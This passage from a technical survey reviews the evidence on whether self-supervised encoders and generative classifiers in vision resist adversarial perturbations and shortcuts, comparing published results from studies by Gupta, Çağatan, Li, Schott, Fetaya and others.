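Contrastive learning trains an encoder to match two altered copies of the same photograph. The training program crops the photograph twice at random, and may also flip, recolour or blur each copy. The encoder $f$ turns each copy into a vector of length 1. For one copy $x$, the other copy $x^+$ is the positive, and $N$ copies of other photographs, $x_i^-$, are the negatives. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, write the usual loss, called InfoNCE, as the average of

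$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar vectors. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and there are 1,000 negatives, all at right angles to $f(x)$. If the product $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ is 0.5, the correct match gets a probability of 13% and the loss is 2.05. If the product rises to 0.9, the probability is 89% and the loss is 0.12.

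Contrastive methods, including SimCLR and the three versions of MoCo, use the ordinary cross-entropy loss with photographs in place of categories. Picking the right photograph out of 1,001 candidates provides about 10 bits of information, the same as an ImageNet label, although the candidates change at every step.

If agreement between copies were the only goal, the encoder could output the same vector for every image. Researchers call this collapse. A collapsed encoder is perfectly robust, since no perturbation changes its output, but it is useless. Contrastive methods prevent collapse by pushing negatives apart. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, describe several other ways to prevent it:

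- Self-distillation, as in BYOL and DINO, trains one network to match the output of a second network on the other copy. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's.
- SwAV sorts images into clusters of equal size and trains both copies to land in the same cluster.
- Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise correlations between features, so the features cannot all carry the same information.

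Masked prediction uses a single view. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides patches of an image and learns to rebuild their pixels from the rest. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, instead predicts the representation of the hidden part. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) explains that this is meant to favour higher-level structure over exact texture and noise.

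### Which features these objectives keep

These objectives use only random crops, colour changes and masks, not worst-case perturbations. They could still improve robustness if they happened to discard brittle features.

Contrastive learning and self-distillation discard whatever differs between the two copies. Blurring one copy removes its finest detail, which should discourage the encoder from relying on it. But a faint texture that covers a cow's whole coat survives cropping and flipping, and it helps the encoder tell one photograph from another. Most non-robust features would probably survive this kind of training too, since Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary PGD examples usually keep their target label after similar alterations.

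A masked autoencoder minimises squared pixel error, so learning a faint pattern reduces its loss less than learning a strong one. If the coat's spots are 4 steps lighter or darker than its average, leaving them out adds a squared error of 16 per pixel. Mistaking sand for grass, which differ by 40 steps, adds 1,600. However, storing the detail needed to rebuild pixels could increase superposition. A JEPA can leave out unpredictable details such as sensor noise, but it may still represent a regular texture, because the texture is predictable from the visible part of the coat.

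The head can still learn to rely on brittle features, because researchers usually train it on labels and unaltered images. If the representation contains both robust and brittle features, the head may put most of its weight on the brittle ones, as the most accurate classifier did in the earlier example with a wide and a narrow input. Learning additional robust features is therefore not enough unless the encoder also leaves out the brittle ones or the head ignores them.

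### The same network with and without labels

The cleanest test of premise 2 changes only the training objective. Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) with three objectives and nearly the same image alterations, and averaged the results over five runs. The first objective was cross-entropy with labels. The second was supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to treat all images of a class as positives for each other. The third was contrastive learning without labels. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255.

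| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Labels, contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| No labels, contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The encoder trained without labels did worst on both datasets and under the other attacks in the study, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts. Adding labels to the contrastive loss helped in every case, and *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also reports that label information made contrastive learning more robust. Although the attack budget was only an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, all three networks still failed on most images.

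Gupta and colleagues attribute the robustness gap to false negatives. Without labels, the training program treats two photographs of different cats as a negative pair and pushes them apart. This spreads the images evenly over the sphere of possible representations, so each class takes up more room and more images lie near a boundary between classes. In the network trained with the supervised contrastive loss, images from different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images from the same class, compared with 1.19 times in the network trained without labels. Removing likely false negatives during training closed up to 68% of the gap.

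That intervention is good evidence that false negatives contribute, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause. About one negative in ten shares the anchor's class in CIFAR-10, compared with about one in a thousand in ImageNet, so if false negatives were the whole cause, the robustness gap should nearly vanish on ImageNet. But under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet had 4.41% accuracy, and a network trained on labels had 16.16%. These were published networks with different training recipes, so the comparison is less controlled than the one on CIFAR. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances within and between classes for eight encoders on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness.

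*Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, by Mehlman and Narayanan, reports instead that contrastive features resist adversarial perturbations better than features learned from labels. Both findings could hold if the features change less but the head magnifies the change. Defending premise 2 would still require the whole classifier to be more robust.

### Published encoders on ImageNet

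Çağatan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, which is also the most favourable to self-supervised learning. They tested seven published self-supervised encoders, each with a linear head trained on ImageNet labels, and one network trained on labels. All were ResNet-50s. Averaged over many attacks, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5% for the label-trained network and from 74.6% to 40.5% for MoCo v3, the best of the self-supervised encoders. They conclude that self-supervised models are consistently more robust on ImageNet.

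The paper's averages do not support the word "consistently". SwAV fell from 75.3% to 32.6%, SimCLR from 68.9% to 32.1% and DINO from 75.3% to 34.2%, so three of the seven ended up below the label-trained network. The averages are also a poor measure of robust accuracy, because they can rise when a model does better against weak attacks.

The supplement to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* lists the 34 attacks separately. Eighteen find a new perturbation for each image, and 16 use one universal perturbation for all images. The table gives accuracy for four of the networks.

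| Test | Labels | MoCo v3 | Barlow Twins | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1% | 74.6% | 71.2% | 75.3% |
| Changing one pixel | 73.3% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| SPSA (estimates the gradient by random probing) | 69.5% | 69.9% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| Average of 16 universal attacks | 38.0% | 47.8% | 40.2% | 37.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 0.25/255 | 35.3% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 26.5% |
| Square Attack | 0.9% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
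| PGD, 40 steps, 1/255 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 34 attacks | 34.5% | 40.5% | 36.5% | 32.6% |

The supplement gives the PGD budgets as 0.25 and 1 without a unit. The unit is almost certainly 1/255, because the supplement's one-step scores for two encoders match, to two decimal places, those that Gupta and colleagues report at 0.25/255 and 1/255.

MoCo v3 leads the label-trained network by 6 points on average, and universal attacks account for more than three-quarters of that lead. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of photographs, so it is much weaker than one made for a single photograph. At 1/255, a quarter of the budget common on ImageNet, none of the eight networks kept more than 1.5% accuracy. By comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Li, Liu and colleagues used as a baseline kept 38.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

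At 0.25/255, MoCo v3 and Barlow Twins lead by about 7 points under PGD, which may be a real difference, but that version of PGD was fairly weak. Çağatan and Gupta both tested a BYOL encoder with 74.6% clean accuracy, apparently the same published one. At 0.25/255, it scored 39.6% in Çağatan's PGD test, 32.6% in Gupta's PGD test and 17.3% under AutoAttack, where it led the label-trained network by only about 1 point.

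The encoder's design also matters. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, and a large one trained with DINO kept 8.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at 1/255, far more than any of the ResNets. Even for a single design, though, the ranking of labels and self-supervision depends on the perturbation budget. Gupta and colleagues also tested a transformer of the same type trained on labels. In their PGD test at 1/255, it kept 27.5%, compared with 14.1% for DINO and 2.4% for MoCo v3, but under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, DINO was ahead, with 51.5% against 47.0%.

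Robustness can also differ widely among label-free methods that share a loss. All three versions of MoCo use InfoNCE, but attacks reduced average accuracy by 71% of its clean value for the first version, 52% for the second and 46% for the third. The second version added a small nonlinear network between the encoder and the loss, along with stronger image alterations, and the third added a prediction network. Çağatan and colleagues credit these added networks for most of the gain, but acknowledge that they could not fully control for the alterations. SimCLR also uses InfoNCE, and did worse than MoCo v3.

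### Linear probes, fine-tuning and other tasks

Çağatan and colleagues also tested the ImageNet encoders on other image datasets, keeping the encoders frozen and training new linear heads. The label-trained encoder averaged 31.2% accuracy under attack, while the self-supervised ones averaged between 32.4% and 40.3%. Across the eight encoders, the percentage drop in accuracy on these datasets under attacks made for single images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the drop on ImageNet.

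Fine-tuning reduced this correlation to 0.12, although for universal attacks it remained at 0.88. The gap between the label-trained encoder and the others also narrowed considerably. So we can infer little about the fine-tuned network from the encoder's resistance to perturbations made for a particular image.

In segmentation, a network assigns a category to every pixel, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. On one standard dataset, with frozen encoders, attacks reduced the score from 74.2 to 16.5 for the label-trained encoder. The self-supervised encoders scored between 75.6 and 77.9 before the attacks and between 18.9 and 20.5 under them. In person detection, the label-trained encoder scored 18.0 under attack, in the middle of the self-supervised range of 13.1 to 22.0. The segmentation and detection systems both add large components on top of the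 encoder, and an attacker can exploit those components too.

One test in the study reverses its main result. Çağatan and colleagues attacked linear probes on CIFAR-10 with a single FGSM step at the smaller budget. The label-trained encoder kept 42.8% accuracy, a drop of 53%, while the self-supervised encoders kept 19.4% to 37.9%, drops of 58% to 79%. The label-trained encoder also came first on CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it came last, with 62.3% compared with 66.9% to 79.9% for the others. Such a weak attack cannot establish which network is robust, but the reversal shows how much the ranking depends on the head and on whether the encoder stays frozen.

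To find out where the perturbation does its damage, the researchers compared the change in the head's scores $l$ with the change in the encoder's features $f$:

$$M = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|l - l_{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\text{mean}\,\|f - f_{\text{adv}}\|_2}$$

On ImageNet, $M$ was 3.0 for the label-trained network and between 7.7 and 17.4 for the self-supervised ones. $M$ depends on the scale of the features, so this difference alone doesn't show that self-supervised features are steadier and that their heads magnify small changes. Halving every feature and doubling the head's weights would double $M$ without changing any prediction.

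A second ratio, $D$, avoids this problem by comparing changes in direction, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a $D$ of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a $D$ of 1.5 and lost 58%. For frozen encoders, a regression on both ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. With eight networks and two predictors, a fit that good is not very surprising. The fit was much weaker after fine-tuning.

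### Attacking the encoder without its head

A more direct way to judge an encoder is to ignore the head altogether. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, do this by searching for the perturbed image $\hat x$ whose representation is furthest from that of the original $x$. They then check whether it has come closer to the representation of some other image $x'$. The probability of this is the breakaway risk:

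$$P\left[d(f(\hat x), f(x')) < d(f(\hat x), f(x))\right]$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between representations, and $x$ and $x'$ are random images. The comparison with other images solves the scale problem that affects $M$. A small shift where representations are crowded together can matter more than a larger shift where they are far apart.

Their other main measure, the overlap risk, concerns attacks on pairs of images. The attacker perturbs $x$ to bring its representation closer to that of $x'$, and perturbs $x'$ to bring its representation closer to that of $x$. The encoder has confused the two if the representation of the perturbed $x'$ is closer to $f(x)$ than that of the perturbed $x$.

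Many companies build private classifiers on public encoders. With this kind of attack, someone who has only the encoder can alter a picture of a cat so that the encoder gives it the representation of a dog. Petrov and Kwiatkowska show that such images can fool a linear classifier on top of MoCo v2. None of the encoders they compared was best on every measure.

Li and colleagues measured how much damage an attack can do by targeting the representation alone, without using the classification head. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 78.51% on clean images. Perturbations that only pushed the representation away from its original value lowered this to 33.20%, and an attack on the classification loss, which also uses the head, lowered it to 0.78%. The encoder was therefore unstable by itself, and knowledge of the head let the attacker exploit that instability much more effectively.

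An attack on the full InfoNCE loss still left accuracy at 70.31%, so a researcher who tested only against the training loss would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

### Each training method has its own non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Li and colleagues, examines whether the non-robust features of label-trained networks are useful to other training methods. Ilyas and colleagues had tested these features only on other networks trained on labels. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it is useful in several kinds of training.

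Let $U(g,T)$ be the accuracy of a linear probe after training method $T$ has learned from images containing only the features $g$, and let $U(T)$ be the accuracy after it has learned from the original images. The cross-paradigm relative usefulness of $g$ is the lowest ratio over all the methods:

$$\min_T \frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}$$

They tested four methods: training on labels, contrastive learning, masked prediction and diffusion, which learns to remove noise from images. They rebuilt the training images from a robust or a standard network's features, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. On CIFAR-10, the ratios were:

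| Features in the training images | Labels | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| Non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |

On a set of larger images in 200 categories, the non-robust ratio was 0.645 for training on labels and between 0.074 and 0.141 for the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training rather than real features of the images.

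This conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The images with non-robust features were ordinary photographs of something other than their label, altered by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.5, and only this faint alteration matched the label. Training on the labels therefore strongly favored learning the alteration, while a self-supervised encoder was trained without labels and could learn from the whole visible photograph. The low ratios show that self-supervised encoders tend not to pick out these patterns, but not that the patterns carry no information about real images, since the label-trained network used them to classify real photographs.

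Self-supervised encoders also have non-robust features. In an appendix, Li and colleagues started from random noise and made noise-like images that an encoder represented similarly to real photographs. They did this for each self-supervised method, then trained all four methods on these images. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%.

| Encoder used to make the images | Trained on labels | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
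|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each method learned most from its own patterns, though contrastive learning learned about as much from masked patterns as from its own. The contrastive result is the strongest evidence against premise 2, because an encoder trained without labels had learned patterns that look like noise to people, and those patterns alone were enough for 60% accuracy on real images. Changing the objective therefore seems to affect which brittle features a network learns, without removing them.

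This also helps explain which adversarial examples transfer. Li and colleagues found that examples made on one label-trained network usually fooled label-trained networks of other designs but rarely fooled encoders trained by another method, even when both networks were ResNets. Attacks would therefore be harder for someone who has to guess how a network was trained, but not for someone with access to it.

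An attacker with that access could defeat all four encoders. Li and colleagues trained them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then used AutoAttack to attack each encoder and its linear head together, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Robust accuracy was 0.00% for the encoder trained on labels, 0.22% for contrastive learning, 2.33% for masked prediction and 3.41% for diffusion. The last two encoders add random masks or noise to their input, so the researchers attacked them with a version of AutoAttack designed for randomness. The encoders also differed in design, so the small lead of masked prediction and diffusion may not come from their training objectives.

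Training on images rebuilt from a robust encoder hardly made the self-supervised encoders more robust, and helped them even less than it had helped a label-trained network. With images from a robust label-trained encoder, the contrastive, masked and diffusion encoders scored 0.23%, 2.73% and 2.54%, while the label-trained network had reached 12.37% in a similar test.

These results are compatible with Çağatan's. Averages of 30% to 40% and robust accuracy near zero can describe the same encoder, because the averages include one-pixel changes, universal perturbations and budgets as small as 0.25/255. The two studies agree where their attacks are comparable. PGD at 1/255 left Çağatan's ResNets with at most 1.5% accuracy, and a larger budget can only lower that. Some self-supervised encoders may need a slightly larger perturbation to fail, but all of them fail well within the usual budgets.

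### Visible changes and chest X-rays

Newer and larger encoders do well on a different kind of test. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They overlaid geometric patterns on photographs, pasted objects into them, added noise and blur, and tested artistic renderings of the same categories. They did not limit the size of the changes or use the models' gradients.

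The changes caused errors on 34.3% of images for models trained on labels, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 27.9% for contrastive models, a group that includes models trained to match images with captions. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest error rate, 10.3%. But Swin V2, which was trained on labels, had a rate of 16.8%, far below the self-supervised average. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the training method matters little compared with model size and careful data selection. A model ten times as large had an error rate about 13 points lower, while ten times as much data lowered it by about 3 points.

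These are mostly tests of image corruption and distribution shift, and none involves a search for the worst small perturbation. DINOv2's result is good evidence that it recognises objects in unusual pictures. Çağatan and colleagues also tested DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder against adversarial attacks, and found that neither model was consistently robust or consistently fragile.

JEPA encoders have had an even milder test. Mansur and colleagues froze four of them, three trained on medical images and one, I-JEPA, on ImageNet. They then trained small networks on top to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Chance is 0.5, and the four encoders scored only 0.58 to 0.65 on clean images.

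The researchers used two attacks that need no gradients. SPSA was allowed changes of up to 0.20 (51/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. The Boundary Attack starts with a large change that alters the prediction, then gradually shrinks that change. I-JEPA's score fell from 0.65 to 0.60 under SPSA and to 0.53 under the Boundary Attack. The three medical encoders lost at most 0.01 under either attack.

This doesn't show that the medical encoders are robust. The ResNets in Çağatan's study also kept most of their accuracy under SPSA, but PGD reduced it to almost zero. A classifier that starts at 0.58 also has little room to drop. Changing brightness or contrast, which I-JEPA handled well, did lower the medical encoders' scores by up to 0.11. The medical study had no label-trained encoder for comparison, so it doesn't show whether JEPA training helped or hurt.

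Mansur and colleagues also tried to block perturbations by rounding. They matched each part of the representation to the nearest of 128 stored vectors, on the theory that a small change would usually leave the nearest vector the same. They trained this version on clean images only, and it lost accuracy under every attack and corruption they tried. I-JEPA again lost the most, falling from 0.70 to 0.56 under SPSA. Rounding works when the perturbation is small compared with the distance between the stored values, as with black and white pixels, but it doesn't protect the representation if the encoder has already turned a small change in the image into a large one.

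## Generative classifiers: modelling the whole input

A self-supervised encoder needs a head to classify, and the head usually learns from labels as an ordinary classifier does. A generative classifier has no such head. It models what inputs of each class look like and picks the class that best explains the input. It still trains on labels, but it learns to predict the image from the label, whereas an ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns to predict the label from the image.

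Bayes' rule turns a model of images into a classifier:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here the likelihood $p(x \mid y)$ is how probable the image $x$ is among images of class $y$, and $p(y)$ is how common the class is. The denominator is the same for every class, so if all classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the highest likelihood.

### Why one easy cue is not enough

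Suppose that most photographs of cows show grass. An ordinary classifier can get most of its training photographs right from the grass alone, and gradient starvation then slows its learning of everything else. A generative model has to account for every pixel value in the photograph. If the values are $x_1$ to $x_n$, its training objective is

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y)$$

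Learning that cows stand on grass improves the terms for the background but barely improves the terms for the cow's coat. The coat terms keep changing the weights until the model has learned the coat too.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) checked this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* on the task of recognising toxic online comments. They tracked the size of the gradient on comments for which a misleading cue happened to give the right answer. The gradient soon fell to almost nothing for the ordinary classifier but rose slightly during training for the generative one.

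But the argument also applies to brittle features. A faint texture on the coat is part of the photograph, so a good generative model will learn it, and a classifier that applies Bayes' rule to that model will use the texture if it helps separate the classes.

### Classifying with a diffusion model

The diffusion model used here is a network that receives a noisy image and a class, and predicts the noise. Li, Kumar and Pathak use such a model to classify a photograph $x$ as follows:

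1. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$, and mix the noise into the photograph to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1 for light noise and near 0 for heavy noise.
2. Let the network predict the noise in $x_t$ once for each class, as if the photograph belonged to that class.
3. Compute the squared error of each prediction.
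4. Repeat this with many noises and average the errors for each class.
5. Choose the class with the lowest average error.

Knowing the correct class should help the network to separate the noise from the picture. Apart from a constant and the weights given to different noise levels, minus the average error approximates the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\|^2\right]$$

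Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The 2025 paper's formula lacks the minus sign, but its procedure correctly picks the lowest error.

Here is an example with two classes, three noises and invented errors:

| Noise | Error if "cat" | Error if "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41 | 43 |
| Second | 118 | 117 |
| Third | 75 | 80 |
| Average | 78 | 80 |

The classifier chooses "cat". If the two classes are equally common, its probability is

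$$\frac{e^{-78}}{e^{-78}+e^{-80}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 88\%$$

The errors vary far more between noises than between classes. If the program tried "cat" only with the second noise and "dog" only with the first, "dog" would win with an error of 43 against 118, so it is better to test every class with the same noises. In this example, an attacker can change the answer with a perturbation that shifts the difference between the two average errors by just over 2, even though both averages are around 80.

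### Five benchmarks with misleading cues

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested generative classifiers on five standard benchmarks for shortcuts and distribution shift:

- Waterbirds has pictures of land birds and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds.
- CelebA asks whether a person has blond hair, and very few of the blond people in it are men.
- Camelyon17 has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing.
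- FMoW has satellite images from several regions, with training and test images from different periods.
- CivilComments is the collection of online comments, in which mentions of some groups of people correlate with toxicity.

For Camelyon17, the metric is accuracy at the new hospital. For the others, it is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test examples that the classifier handles worst, such as water birds on land.

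The researchers compared the generative classifiers with standard training and with three methods designed to counter misleading cues. Two of these find the examples that a first network gets wrong and give them more weight when training a second network. The third balances the classes. The researchers gave none of the methods information about which cue was misleading, and chose all settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data.

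| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy, standard | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Shifted or worst-group accuracy, standard | Same, best of the three other methods | Same, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
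| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best under every shift, but its margin varied widely. On Waterbirds it more than doubled worst-group accuracy, while on CelebA simple class balancing did almost as well. On CivilComments its worst-group accuracy was 8.1 points higher than with standard training, but its ordinary accuracy was 10.8 points lower, which many users would consider a bad trade-off.

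The diffusion network is also larger than a ResNet-50, with 395 million parameters compared with 26 million, although larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion models also worked on images that a pretrained network had compressed. When the researchers replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted only to the benchmark's images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, but accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Pretraining may therefore explain part of the result on Waterbirds, but even without it the generative classifier was still far ahead of the others.

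The text benchmark allowed a cleaner comparison, because the same network can be trained on three different tasks. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when trained to predict the label from the comment, 35.4% when trained to predict the comment's words and then the label, and 61.4% when trained to predict the words from the label. Modelling the input did not help while the network still predicted the label from the comment, which fits the results for self-supervised encoders with linear heads.

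None of these tests involves an attacker. They are evidence about shortcuts and distribution shift, not about adversarial perturbations.

### A preference for consistent cues

To find out when each kind of classifier wins, Li, Kumar and Pathak studied artificial data with labels $y = \pm 1$. A reliable input has mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A shortcut input equals $yB$ for 90% of examples and $-yB$ for the rest, where $B$ sets its size. About a thousand further inputs are pure noise. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. Its weights are

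$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$$

With unlimited data, each weight is proportional to the input's mean in the positive class divided by its variance. For $\sigma = 0.15$, the reliable input's weight is $1/0.0225 \approx 44$. For $B = 1$, the shortcut has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 2.2. At $\sigma = 0.6$, the reliable input's weight drops to 2.8, and the classifier is wrong on about 37% of the examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

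The experiments followed this pattern. At $\sigma = 0.15$, linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression, the discriminative method, relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. At $\sigma = 0.6$, logistic regression did better than linear discriminant analysis, both on ordinary data and on data where the shortcut was misleading.

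The strength of the noise inputs also affected which classifier did better. With 32 training examples, strong noise led logistic regression to overfit, and the generative classifier did better on both ordinary and shifted data. With weak noise, logistic regression did better on both. With intermediate noise, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and the generative classifier did better under shift, as was the case for the two kinds of classifier on CelebA and CivilComments.

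Dividing by the variance also made the most accurate classifier, linear discriminant analysis, fragile in the two-Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues. Preferring consistent cues helps against a shortcut, because the shortcut is wrong for some examples. But it can make a classifier more vulnerable to an attacker, because a faint texture may be perfectly consistent until someone alters it. Even a perfect generative model of such data would still give a brittle classifier.

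### Early results on handwritten digits

The argument for the adversarial robustness of generative classifiers is that a slightly altered picture of a cat still doesn't look like a dog, so a good model of dogs should give it a low likelihood. The classifier could also reject any input that is unlikely under every class.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier on this idea. They trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. This is a network that learns to turn a short code $z$ into an image $G_y(z)$, along with an encoder that finds codes for given images. An attacker could fool the encoder, so they dropped it after training. To classify an image, their method searches directly for the code that best reproduces it, once for each digit. The score is

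$$\max_z \left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_y(z) - x\|_2^2 - \text{a penalty for unusual codes}\right]$$

This design gives some protection that can be proved. Leave out the penalty, and let $d_y$ be the distance from the image to the closest image that the correct digit's model can produce, and $d_c$ the same distance for a rival. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\epsilon$ changes each distance by at most $\epsilon$, so the prediction stays the same if

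$$\epsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2}$$

If the distances are 3 and 7, for instance, no perturbation smaller than 2 can change the answer. The full bound of Schott and colleagues includes the penalty and assumes that the search finds the best code.

They attacked the model with and without gradients, with adversarial examples made for other networks, and with a new attack that moves an image step by step towards the closest image from another class. They report better robustness than earlier models in several norms, and most of the successful adversarial examples looked like something between two digits. The $\ell_\infty$ results were less clear. A version that first rounds every pixel to black or white did worse than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at a perturbation budget of 0.3, but better at 0.35.

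The search takes a lot of compute. For each of the ten digits, it tries 8,000 random codes and then takes 50 gradient steps, which makes 80,500 evaluations per image.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed deep Bayes, a method that needs less computation. It keeps the encoder and averages over ten random codes per class. Under white-box PGD on MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, four versions kept between 2.3% and 29.7% accuracy. On a two-class task with aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, they kept 67.3% to 83.9% at a budget of 0.05, about 13/255. Random guessing would give 50% on the two-class task, and the test included only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack.

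On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, two of the fully generative versions had less than 50% clean accuracy. The researchers therefore used features from a network trained on labels as input to the generative classifier, which raised clean accuracy to about 90%.

Deep Bayes was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks. The version they studied scores each class by adding four terms, including how well the latent code reproduces the image and how well it predicts the label. Only the label term differed much between classes, so in practice a small discriminative classifier inside the generative one made the decision. Attacking that term alone, and averaging over 100 codes to reduce randomness, brought accuracy below 5% with perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, they also made an image's features match those of an image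 from another class, which fooled both the classifier and its detector every time.

### How little the class adds to the likelihood

Flow models, which can compute the likelihood exactly, had the same weakness in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019). On CIFAR-10, the paper's basic model needed 3.47 bits per colour value, or roughly 10,700 bits per image. Giving the model the image's class, one of ten, can save at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so training for likelihood does very little to make the model learn what distinguishes the classes.

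A discriminative network can ignore nearly everything in the image because, the argument goes, labels carry too little information. For the same reason, a generative classifier can nearly ignore the label. The basic generative model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding an ordinary classification loss raised this to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

Small differences in likelihood also make adversarial images hard to detect. A model assigns 99.999% probability to one class out of ten when the image's log-likelihood under that class is only about 20 bits higher than under each of the others. Log-likelihood varies by far more than that among ordinary photographs, so a photograph paired with the wrong class does not stand out as unlikely.

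Fetaya and colleagues attacked the classifier and a likelihood-based detector together, limiting the $\ell_2$ perturbation to 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 on CIFAR-10. A gradient-based attack fooled both on only 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, fooled both on every CIFAR-10 image but on no MNIST images. The CIFAR-10 model would have seemed robust if tested only with the gradient-based attack.

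To explain the difference, they blended pairs of images from different classes. Blends of two digits were much less likely under the model than real digits. Blends of two photographs were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs, and the detector accepted every blend, although it rejected about a fifth of real test images. The Boundary Attack works by moving between two images, so on CIFAR-10 the detector did not reject the images along its path.

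The classifier was 98% accurate on digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs, but it assigned blends at least as high a likelihood as real images, as happened with ordinary photographs. Fetaya and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to variation unrelated to the class, such as the background. The class determines most of the pixels in a plain image of a digit, but not in a photograph of a cat.

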